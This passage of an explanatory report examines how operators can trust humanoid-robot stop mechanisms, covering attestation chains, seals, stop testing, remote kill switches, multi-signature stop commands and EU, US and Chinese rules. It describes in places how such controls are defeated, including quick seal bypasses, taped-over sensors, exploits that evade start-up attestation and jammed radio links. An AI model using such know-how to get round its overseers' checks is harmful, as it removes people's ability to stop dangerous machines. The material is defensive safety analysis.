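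Certification adds an outside body that checks a product against a standard. A certificate covers one version of the product under stated conditions, so the operator has to find out what it doesn't cover. Ding and colleagues are unusually careful to state that they don't claim a certified level for the whole humanoid, and they label each timing figure by its origin. The light curtain's 11 milliseconds come from a data sheet, the limit on the radio link is a setting, and the robot's stopping time was measured from video.

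An operator could reasonably ask any supplier for the same labels. A brochure might truthfully describe a humanoid as "built with SIL 3 components" even though nobody has established a safety level for the part that keeps it upright. After a software update, the robot may also no longer match the version that the certifier examined.

### Attestation

An operator who has read the safety case still doesn't know whether the robot in aisle 7 runs the software that the case describes. Attestation addresses this. A security chip in the robot signs a report of which software the robot has loaded, and the operator's server checks the report:

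1. When the safety processor starts, a small program that nobody can change computes the fingerprint of the next program and sends it to the chip before starting that program.
2. The chip combines the fingerprint with a value it already holds.
3. Each program does the same for whatever it loads next, including the file with the speed and distance limits.
4. The server sends the chip a fresh random number.
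5. The chip signs its stored value and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
6. The server checks the signature and the number, then compares the stored value with the approved one.

The second step makes the record hard to falsify. If the chip holds the value $R_{\text{old}}$ and receives the fingerprint $m$, it computes

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints and $\|$ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Programs can add to the record but can't overwrite it. A tampered program that loads third can't erase the trace of its own loading, because the second program sent its fingerprint to the chip before it started. The random number prevents replays, as it does for run permits.

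This works well with run permits. If each robot attaches a report to every permit request, the server can refuse a permit to any robot with altered software or limits, and that robot will stop within 10 minutes.

The report describes only what the robot loaded, though, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program leaves the start-up record unchanged. The fingerprint check every minute narrows this gap, unless the attacker has also taken over the part that runs it. The chip must also sit with the safety processor, because a chip on the AI's computer can report only on the AI's software. Even then, the report won't reveal physical tampering such as tape over the laser scanner.

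A matching report also proves only that the robot runs the software the manufacturer approved, and that software may contain an error or a backdoor. An outside laboratory could check the source code for both, compile its own copy and compare fingerprints. The manufacturer would have to disclose the code and use a build process that produces an identical program every time.

### Publishing how to stop the robot

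A trigger should stay secure even if attackers know its design. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should meet this standard, with only the key kept secret, and cryptographers have long accepted the principle. Manufacturers often worry that disclosure helps attackers, but a trigger that relies on hidden wiring is vulnerable as soon as a technician who knows the layout changes jobs.

Satyress, a Californian company, has published instructions for stopping its robot by damaging it. The robot, ThreeHalves, is meant for wildfires, disaster zones and toxic industrial sites. It has a humanoid upper body on a four-legged base, stands more than six feet (1.8 metres) tall and can carry chainsaws. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek article carried by ChinaTechNews, the company says that brakes and pin locks immobilise the robot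 if a system fails, and that piercing its shared air reservoirs stops it moving. The company also says on its website that an ordinary American doorway would slow the robot considerably, that it can't turn round in certain narrow hallways, and that customers can have larger horns fitted to keep it from passing through pedestrian doors.

Information about physical safeguards has an advantage over a certificate because operators can understand it without trusting software. A firefighter can see an air reservoir and understand why a machine that runs on compressed air stops when the air escapes. A doorway that is too narrow works against every kind of attacker. Publishing this information also helps attackers less than one might fear, because knowing how to pierce a reservoir lets someone cause an unnecessary stop but doesn't help anyone prevent a necessary one. Detailed drawings of the brakes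 would be riskier to publish, since they might show where to put a wedge to keep the brakes from engaging.

The evidence is thin, because the article reports the company's own description and no test results. Some people online suspect that the robot is an art project. To pierce a reservoir, someone has to get close to a machine with chainsaws or shoot at it, which may be illegal. ThreeHalves isn't being developed as an autonomous robot, so its brakes and locks don't have to withstand an AI that controls the body. Designers of a two-legged robot could copy the openness more easily than the mechanism, because locking all the joints in mid-step would tip the robot over.

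### Attack tests and seals

Even a design that looks sound on paper needs testing by people who try to break it. The operator or manufacturer can hire an outside team, give it the means and access listed in one row of the table, and pay a bonus for success. If a trigger has a flaw and each team has a 30% chance of finding it, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five teams will, provided their methods differ enough to make their results independent. Five teams that run the same software tools may do little better than one.

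Without such tests, manufacturers can badly misjudge their own products, as seals show. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then repair or replace it without the inspector noticing. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) explains how a team at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, carried out its assessments. The team had been studying the problem for 13 years by then. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The researchers learned to defeat all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

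The team later extended the work to 244 designs, whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, more than half were in use for critical applications and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. The results were these:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
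| Cost of repeating the attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

Expensive seals were hardly better. In a linear fit to the results of 393 attacks, each extra dollar of price went with about a quarter of a second more attack time, and price explained only about 1% of the variation. The times are for one well-practised person working alone and exclude the time spent devising and rehearsing the attack. A technician opening the warehouse robot's safety processor just once would therefore need longer, but someone who did it for a living might not.

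Johnston (2006) concludes in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that every seal can be defeated and that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard theirs is to defeat. The users' error matters most, because an operator who trusts the seal will not investigate further. The bypasses that German inspectors examined took about 12 minutes each on average, and defeating a typical seal would have added less than a minute for someone who had practised.

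Seals are still worth using at a few cents each. Small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the 79 designs, and an inspector who knows how people attack a particular seal can look for the traces. Los Alamos National Laboratory also notes that defeating a seal doesn't necessarily mean the whole security programme has failed. On the warehouse robot, a seal can back up the tamper circuit that erases the keys, but the claim about the overnight attacker should never depend on the seal alone.

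The Los Alamos researchers refused to distribute their methods freely but offered to work with manufacturers and government agencies. A robot maker could similarly publish that a team broke the trigger and under what conditions, but withhold the method until every robot has been repaired.

### What clean trials can prove

Operators tend to find a demonstration more convincing than any document. How much it proves depends on the number of trials. If a stop fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians exclude a value of $p$ at 95% confidence when it would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of

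$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good for more than about 20 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure chances excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 12 | Above 22% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The twelve communication-loss trials in the Siemens cell, all without a failure, therefore do not rule out a stop that fails one time in five. The first row of the table applies to any one of the four kinds of interruption taken alone, such as a disconnected antenna. If one trial failed, the team would need about 473 trials instead of 300 to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

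Failure rates per hour are far harder to demonstrate. The same reasoning gives

$$T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

for the number of failure-free hours $T$ needed to exclude a rate above $\lambda$. SIL 3, the strictest level for machinery, requires fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour for a function in frequent use. That takes about 30 million hours, or some 3,400 robot-years. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need 34 years, and one dangerous failure along the way would extend this to about 54. To demonstrate the total for the Siemens emergency stop on an ordinary machine, 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, would take about 46,500 robot-years. Waiting is therefore no way to obtain the failure rate that the balance program lacks.

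The operating hours are weaker evidence than they seem for two further reasons. A dead trigger can go unnoticed until someone needs it, so an hour counts as failure-free only if a later test shows that the trigger was still working. Hours with old software may also be poor evidence about new software. If the manufacturer updates the robots every month, a fleet of 100 collects about 73,000 hours between updates, enough to exclude only failure rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 400 times the SIL 3 limit.

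This arithmetic does not apply to an attacker, because it assumes that the trials resemble what the robot will meet later, and an attacker looks for a condition that nobody tested.

### Stop tests that the operator runs

The operator can collect evidence more cheaply than the manufacturer because the robots are already in the building. If staff test all 100 robots on each of 250 working days, they run 25,000 tests a year. A year without a failure would exclude an average failure chance above about 0.012% per test. That average could be low even if one robot were much less reliable than the rest, and the 250 tests of any particular robot would exclude only a failure chance above 1.2%.

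The test has to exercise the whole chain, including the cameras. Staff could roll a dummy towards the robot at walking speed and check that the robot stops before the dummy reaches it. They could vary the dummy's clothes and posture from day to day, sometimes placing it in a crouch. They could also enter a wrong speed limit on purpose and see whether the fingerprint check detects it.

Every test stops the robot, and a humanoid can fall when it stops. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall, daily tests on 100 robots would cause a fall about every ten days. The daily test should therefore start with the robot standing on both feet and nobody near it. Tests while the robot walks or reaches can be less frequent, perhaps with a frame to catch it.

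A test at eight every morning will not catch a technician who removes the tape from a sensor at five to eight. If someone bypasses the trigger for 10% of the working week, a weekly test at a random working time has a 10% chance of catching it, and the cumulative chance takes 22 weeks to reach 90%. Weekly random tests alone can't support the claim that someone outside the warehouse notices within a week. To support it, the robot must also send its records to someone the supervisor doesn't control, such as the insurer. These records must include every change of mode and every period in which a sensor detected no movement.

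### Two sides who must trust one instrument

Arms-control inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the country that owns the warhead (the host) wants to keep its design secret. A radiation detector could confirm that the warhead is real, but its readings would reveal too much about the design. The two sides therefore agree on an instrument that takes the full measurement internally and shows only a green or a red light. Either side could alter the instrument while alone with it, so the host has to be sure that it doesn't record secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green.

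The warehouse operator wants proof that the trigger works, but the manufacturer doesn't want to hand over its source code. The manufacturer, or an insurer, also wants proof that the operator hasn't disabled the trigger, but the operator doesn't want video of the warehouse to leave the building.

The method of revealing only the result of a check carries over well to humanoid robots. Attestation can show the operator whether the software passes a check without revealing the code. In the other direction, the robot can report that its cameras passed a check without sending any pictures.

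The preference for simple hardware also applies to robots, at least in part. Inspectors prefer instruments with few, old-fashioned components because a modern processor has too many places to hide something for anyone to search them all. The hardwired timer and the watchdog could meet that standard, but a neural network that recognises people in camera images never will.

Random selection is perhaps the most useful method. The host supplies several identical instruments, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The warehouse operator could buy 110 safety processors for 100 robots and send 10, chosen at random, to a laboratory. If the manufacturer had built a hidden weakness into half of them, the laboratory would almost certainly receive at least one weak processor. If only five were weak, the chance would drop to 38%. The method is therefore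 much better at catching a widespread weakness than a few doctored units, and in either case the laboratory has to recognise the weakness when it examines the processor.

Both sides in an inspection can also test the instrument on objects whose contents they know. The dummy serves this purpose in the warehouse. Joint custody is the hardest of these methods to apply to robots. An inspection instrument can stay in a locked room under both sides' seals between occasional visits, but a robot works every day, and someone has to charge it, clean it and replace its knee joints.

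### Too little trust and too much

An operator can have all this evidence and still misjudge the trigger. Frequent false trips lead people to doubt a sound trigger and eventually bypass it, so reducing false trips helps most. It would also help to show the supervisor the reason for each stop and a picture, such as a person at 2.8 metres in the left camera, so they can see which stops were genuine.

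Relying on a weak trigger can be more dangerous than having none, because people take more risks when they trust it. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of the times someone steps too close to the moving robot. If staff trust it so much that they step too close 20 times as often, the number of uncaught approaches will be double what it would be without the trigger.

Experience does little to correct this. Someone who works 250 shifts a year beside one robot has about a 2.5% chance of being present for a real breach, so they can go an entire career without seeing any difference between a working trigger and one that doesn't work. The machine operators in the German survey had become complacent in much the same way.

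Training could deliberately show staff the trigger's limits. In their first week, they could watch it stop the robot for a walking dummy, then fail to detect one crouching behind a pallet. Showing a failure is bad for sales, but it gives people a reason to keep their distance from the robot.

### Exaggerated claims

A supplier may see some value in exaggerating, since a thief who believes that nobody can disable the trigger will steal something else. Suppose a stolen robot is worth $10,000 in working order, and an attempt costs the thief $1,000 in tools, time and risk. The attempt is worthwhile if the thief expects more than a 10% chance of success. If the real chance is 30%, disclosing that figure would deter nobody, while claiming perfect security would deter everyone who believed it.

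Claiming that the trigger cannot be disabled deters thieves only until a video shows someone disabling it. Thieves then know how to repeat the attack, so their chance of success may rise from 30% to nearly 100% for every robot of that model at once. Operators who believed the claim will have spent less on locks, guards and inspections. Some will also stop believing the supplier's true statements, including the warning to stay 3 metres away. The claim also won't deter the technician with the tape, who has probably learned the trick from a colleague. A better deterrent is a claim that remains true after thieves learn how the safeguard works, such as that a stolen robot stops within 10 minutes and won't restart without the manufacturer.

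A supplier's claim can also be true when made and become false later. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoids, includes such an allegation. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court.

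Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the filing at length. Gruendel alleges that he found no formal safety procedures when he joined, and that the chief executive and the chief engineer disliked written product requirements. He says that impact tests in July 2025 produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a gash a quarter-inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He pressed for an emergency stop to protect staff working near the robots. According to the suit, the company agreed at first but later largely abandoned the idea, and it removed another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

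Investors allegedly saw a fairly comprehensive safety plan, which the company then weakened. In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron reports Gruendel's claim that this happened in the same month as a large investment round. Gruendel says he warned managers that people could interpret it as fraud.

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that his last detailed warnings also concerned the end of work on safety certification. The company dismissed him a few days later, on 2 September, citing a "change in direction". One of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses a worker within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut this. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. When DDG published its summary in early December 2025, the case was less than two weeks old, and this was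 still one side's account.

Even if Figure disproves every allegation, a buyer would have had trouble telling from outside which account was true. A safety plan describes intentions, so a buyer who has read one still doesn't know whether the emergency stop exists. The buyer can instead ask for dated test results from the exact model being sold, and for a contract that requires the supplier to report within days if it removes a safety measure or stops a certification. It would also help to have direct contact with the supplier's head of safety, and to ask why if that person suddenly leaves.

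## Who may stop the robot, and what the law requires

Making a robot obey every stop command protects people from its AI, but it also gives power to whoever can trigger the stop. That person can halt the robot at a bad moment, threaten to do so, or halt thousands of robots at once.

### Who can misuse a stop

The table compares four ways to stop a robot from outside, using two cases. In the first, the robot is carrying a 15 kg box down a ramp. In the second, a similar robot is helping a hospital patient move from a bed to a chair.

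| Means of stopping | Who could misuse it | Robots it reaches | With a load | With a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | A prankster or a thief | One | The person can see the box, but it may fall on them | A carer can support the patient before pressing |
| Operator's radio stop | An angry employee, or anyone who can block the radio link | All in radio range | The sender may not see the box | The sender may be in another room |
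| Maker's remote stop | An employee, an intruder, or the company itself in a dispute | Every connected robot of that make | Some robots will be on ramps | Some robots will be holding patients |
| Government order to the maker | Officials who exceed their powers, or a foreign government | All in one country, or all that the maker has sold | As for the maker's stop | As for the maker's stop, perhaps without warning to hospitals |

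The stop button is the hardest control to misuse on a large scale, because someone has to stand next to each robot to press it. A radio stop works from a distance. If robots stop whenever they lose their link, as the one in the Siemens cell does, anyone who can block the link can stop them all. Signing the commands doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to send any.

A manufacturer's stop command could soon apply to tens of thousands of robots. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times, and an official expected more than 100,000 for the full year. Security researchers have found flaws that could let outsiders take control of commercial legged robots, so a manufacturer can't assume that only its own staff will send commands.

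A government doesn't need its own switch if it can order the maker to use one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump as saying of robots that people will "always have something to stop them". A government could use the same power to stop the robots in the printing plant of a newspaper hostile to it. A hospital that buys robots from abroad also depends on the maker's government, which may want to pressure the hospital's country.

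If the robot's arms go limp, the patient falls. If it sits down, as the warehouse robot does, it pulls the patient down too. If it freezes, the patient hangs half-standing in its arms until someone comes. It would be better to lower the patient onto the nearest seat and let go, but the fallback controller would need the seat's location.

If a robot is squeezing a patient too hard, holding still is the wrong response. A carer therefore needs one local control that stops the robot and another that releases its grip. Someone in another city can't choose sensibly between the two without seeing the patient.

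### The case for recalling a fleet

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so a fault found in one can also be present in the others. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. About three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and the company halted its driverless cars across the country.

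Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it did harm because the software had misjudged what happened. A humanoid's fallback controller could make a similar mistake by sitting down on someone who had fallen beside it. After one such accident, an operator would have good reason to want every robot with that controller out of service.

Whether the robots should stop immediately depends on how dangerous they are compared with the stop itself. Suppose an update causes a maker's 20,000 robots to injure someone once per million working hours. If each works 16 hours a day, the fleet works 320,000 hours a day and causes about one injury every three days. Stopping them all mid-task can also hurt people. If one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, and one fall in 100 hurts someone, stopping the whole fleet causes 0.2 injuries on average. The faulty robots would cause that many in about 15 hours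 if left running.

The maker could instead lock each robot the next time it sits down to rest. If that happens every two hours, the average wait is one hour, and the fleet works another 20,000 hours before the last robot is locked. The expected harm is then 0.02 injuries, a tenth of the harm from stopping at once. An immediate stop is better only if the fault causes more than about one injury per 100,000 working hours.

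These figures are invented, but they suggest that a maker rarely needs the power to stop a whole fleet while its robots are moving. Preventing a robot from restarting is enough for most recalls, and run permits already make that possible.

Some people want similar controls in the chips that run AI. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Withholding that authorisation would cut off the computing power that a dangerous AI needs. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones.

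### The case against built-in kill switches

Nvidia rejected kill switches in chips in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, which hostile actors would try to exploit. He distinguished it from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible backdoors in its chips, and some American politicians wanted to require chips to report their location.

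The maker may also misuse its own switch. In 2023, security researchers working for an independent repair workshop in Poland reported that software in Newag trains prevented the trains from running after they had been in competitors' workshops. Newag denies responsibility. A robot maker with a remote stop could disable the robots of operators who buy cheaper spare parts and describe this as a safety measure.

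Reber's comparison with phones works less well for humanoids. A lost phone mainly puts its owner's privacy at risk, so it is reasonable to let the owner decide whether it can be wiped. A robot with faulty balance software endangers the people who work beside it, and its owner may want to keep it running because stopping it costs money. Leaving the decision entirely to the owner would therefore give bystanders too little protection.

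Reber's objection is much stronger against a hidden switch that one company controls and that works immediately. A published restart lock that the operator can inspect, and that needs approval from more than one organisation, avoids most of the problem. Nvidia's own Halos system can stop a robot, but sensors and software at the site trigger the stop, which is compatible with Reber's position.

### Requiring permission for remote stops

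In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could block the ignition or sound the horn when customers fell behind on their payments. The devices couldn't stop a moving car, so the customers' cars just wouldn't start. A similar attack on robots could be much worse if the command took effect while a robot was in mid-step.

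Two-person authorisation would have made the stolen login useless on its own. For a robot fleet, a stop command could be a short message that lists the robots' serial numbers, the action, the reason, an expiry time and a single-use number. Two people check the message, and each signs it with a secret key on a separate device. The safety processor in each robot then verifies both signatures, because an intruder who took over the maker's server could skip a check done there.

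Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of obtaining any one person's key, independently of the others, and each person is reachable at short notice 90% of the time:

| Who can stop the fleet | Attacker has enough keys, per year | Enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five people | 4.9% | 99.999% |
| Any two of five people | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| Two particular people | 0.01% | 81% |

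Requiring any two of five people to sign seems the best compromise, because two particular people would be unavailable for almost one emergency in five. The calculation assumes that the attacker steals each key separately. If all five people keep their keys in the same safe, a single burglary defeats the scheme. Choosing signers from different organisations, such as the maker and the operator, also helps, so that one manager can't order both to sign.

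Logging makes misuse easier to prove. Each robot can record a command before carrying it out and send a copy to the operator, the maker and an outside party such as an insurer. If every entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, deleting an entry from one copy leaves a visible break. The log should also show what the robot was doing at the time, so investigators can tell whether the sender stopped it while it was holding someone.

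A rate limit reduces the damage if an attacker gets enough keys. The maker could stop its 20,000 robots in 20 groups of 1,000, with 10 minutes between groups. If the first thousand stops injure patients or shut down a hospital, people have time to cancel the rest. In a legitimate stop, the average robot would wait 95 minutes, and the fleet would work about 32,000 more hours. With the fault described earlier, that would add only 0.03 expected injuries. With a fault 1,000 times as dangerous, it would add about 32, so the signers need a way to lift the limit, perhaps with a third signature.

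A small computer at each site could hold back any command that would stop more than a tenth of the site's robots until someone there approves it. The limit would sit on this computer because a robot can't count how many others have stopped, and an intruder could remove a limit kept on the maker's server. Refused run permits have to count towards the limit too, because they stop robots as effectively as a stop command.

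The sender should also be able to choose a smaller action than a full stop. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a whole company account. For a robot, the equivalents might be cancelling a task, sending the robot to its resting place, locking it, and locking all of a customer's robots. Only the last would need the strictest authorisation.

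Axios also describes OpenAI's new procedure for dangerous AI agents, which requires staff who receive an alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This prevents a dangerous system from being left running because staff can't decide. Thirty minutes would be reasonable for a fault that injures someone every few days, but too long to help when a robot is already swinging its arm at someone.

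None of these checks should apply to a local stop, because a worker who sees a colleague trapped has no time to find a second signer. The button should connect directly to the safety processor and the drives, so it works without the internet, the warehouse network or the maker's server. Nobody should be able to disable it remotely. Staff can test this by disconnecting the network before they press the button. Restarting the robot should involve more caution than stopping it, since an unnecessary stop is usually less serious than putting a dangerous robot back to work.

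### Binding law, drafts and guidance

In December 2026, the main rules had the following status:

| Rule | Status | What it means for stopping a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | Binding until 19 January 2027 | Most machines need an emergency stop |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law; main duties apply from 20 January 2027 | Keeps that duty and adds rules on tampering and remote supervision |
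| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A person must be able to halt a high-risk AI system safely |
| ISO 13850 | Published standard | Describes how an emergency stop should work |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Will cover industrial robots that have to balance |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Moving into final approval in May 2026 | Covers personal care robots |
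| China's six humanoid standards | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 | Suggest a top speed near people |
| China's research guidelines | Guidance | People should be able to suspend or end a robot's operation |
| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposals for drafting | Not yet binding; the notice doesn't mention an emergency stop |

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under EU law, a maker that follows a standard on the official list can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

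ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. The stop must be category 0 or 1, so the robot cannot keep its motors on indefinitely to stay standing. Resetting the button must not restart the robot. The stop also must not hinder the release of a trapped person, which supports giving a carer a separate way to open the robot's hands.

### European law

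The EU's old and new machinery laws both require an emergency stop on most machines. The stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and start protective movements where necessary. This wording suits humanoids because a designer can treat sitting down as a protective movement. The laws exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, but a walking robot with powerful arms is unlikely to qualify.

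The Machinery Regulation also requires safety software to be protected against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. A maker that already logs stop commands and checks the safety software's fingerprint would be partway to meeting these requirements. An outside body must assess safety functions that depend on self-evolving machine learning, and this may apply to monitors that learn to recognise people.

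The Regulation has a provision for people who supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it may let the supervisor stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. On a plain reading, the supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, before taking any of these actions. A maker that stops 20,000 robots at once can't watch all the places where they are working, so such a stop seems hard to reconcile with this provision.

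Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A stop that makes a humanoid fall onto a patient would not meet this requirement. The article also requires two people to confirm certain identifications made by biometric systems, such as face recognition, but it doesn't require two people to approve a stop.

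The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A robot maker has to check the amended text to see which duties apply directly to its machine and which come through the Machinery Regulation.

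### Standards for balancing robots and home robots

According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, work on a new standard began because no existing one covered industrial robots that could lose their balance without power. The ISO project page lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change. Publication should follow by mid-2028.

The draft would cover the warehouse robot, but not the same machine in a hospital or home, because it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, and hazards from extreme conditions such as work in freezers. An operator that wants to send a humanoid into a cold store will therefore need to assess for itself whether the robot can still stop safely there. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their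 workplaces.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to a robot that helps someone out of bed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, welcomes the attention to hazards in the standard's revision but criticises its lack of binding limits, test methods and enforcement. He argues that safety at home depends on how the robot and the person affect each other. For example, an older person may lean on a robot for support and fall when it stops. A test with a healthy adult standing clear of the robot would miss this danger.

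Lee also points out that older people, often the main intended users, have no regular place in the groups that write the standard. Their absence matters when someone has to decide how much time a stop should allow for a person to let go of the robot.

### The United States

No US federal statute appears to require a kill switch in humanoids specifically. OSHA has no robot-specific standard, so it relies on general machine-safety rules and employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall of household products, but a recall normally means a repair, replacement or refund, and the owner may keep using the dangerous robot in the meantime.

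State law offers little more. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The bill covered AI models and the computers that run them, so it would not have set rules for how a robot's body should stop. California could suspend Cruise's taxis quickly because they needed permits to drive on public roads, but a humanoid in a private warehouse normally needs no comparable permit.

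### China's guidelines and standards

China has moved faster to write rules specifically for humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports that the standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The warehouse protocol allows twice that. The article calls the figure both a safety red line and a suggested maximum, which is weaker than an absolute limit.

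On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry released ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* summarises the provisions on control. Robots should remain under effective human supervision and authorisation, and people should be able to stop them. Developers should provide ways for people to intervene, take over control, and suspend, adjust or end operation when necessary. Highly autonomous robots need a dedicated oversight mechanism, a clear boundary between the robot's decisions and the supervisor's authority, and specified points where a person must confirm an action.

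The guidelines are for research institutions and researchers to consult, according to 谷 (2026) in the People's Daily report *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, although the English summary's repeated use of "must" makes them look like law. They cover research and development, so they don't specify who may stop a robot in a warehouse.

Li Tao of Nankai University says that human supervision should mean a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, Science and Technology Daily). Someone at a remote control centre who can't see the patient in the robot's arms lacks the information to understand or judge the situation. The guidelines also call for a new risk assessment after major technical updates or changes of use, which would include moving a warehouse robot into a hospital.

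On 2 December, the industry ministry made a separate proposal to draft nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Its notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start these projects. No robot has to comply with the standards yet. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives 18 months for the drafting, which would last until about mid-2028.

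One of the nine would set ethical requirements. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the other eight, which would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine.

The ethics standard would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, to help keep people from becoming emotionally dependent on robots. The control would not shut down the robot, so the robot could still walk, lift a patient or swing its arms.

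The same standard would require every robot to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier. The identifier could help a recall reach the right machines and investigators trace a robot after an accident. It could also help a government or an intruder single out one organisation's robots, if they can match identifiers to owners.

China is already assigning such codes. More than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies had them by May 2026, according to the technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”*. On 6 November, the ministry published draft rules that would extend a common coding system to all kinds of robots, with comments open until 5 December. The coding standard is voluntary, but companies covered by the rules would in practice have to follow it once the rules refer to it.

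The notice of 2 December does not mention an emergency stop. The standards on mechanical and electrical safety would be the natural place to cover it, and their drafters will have to decide what the stop should do when the robot is holding a person.
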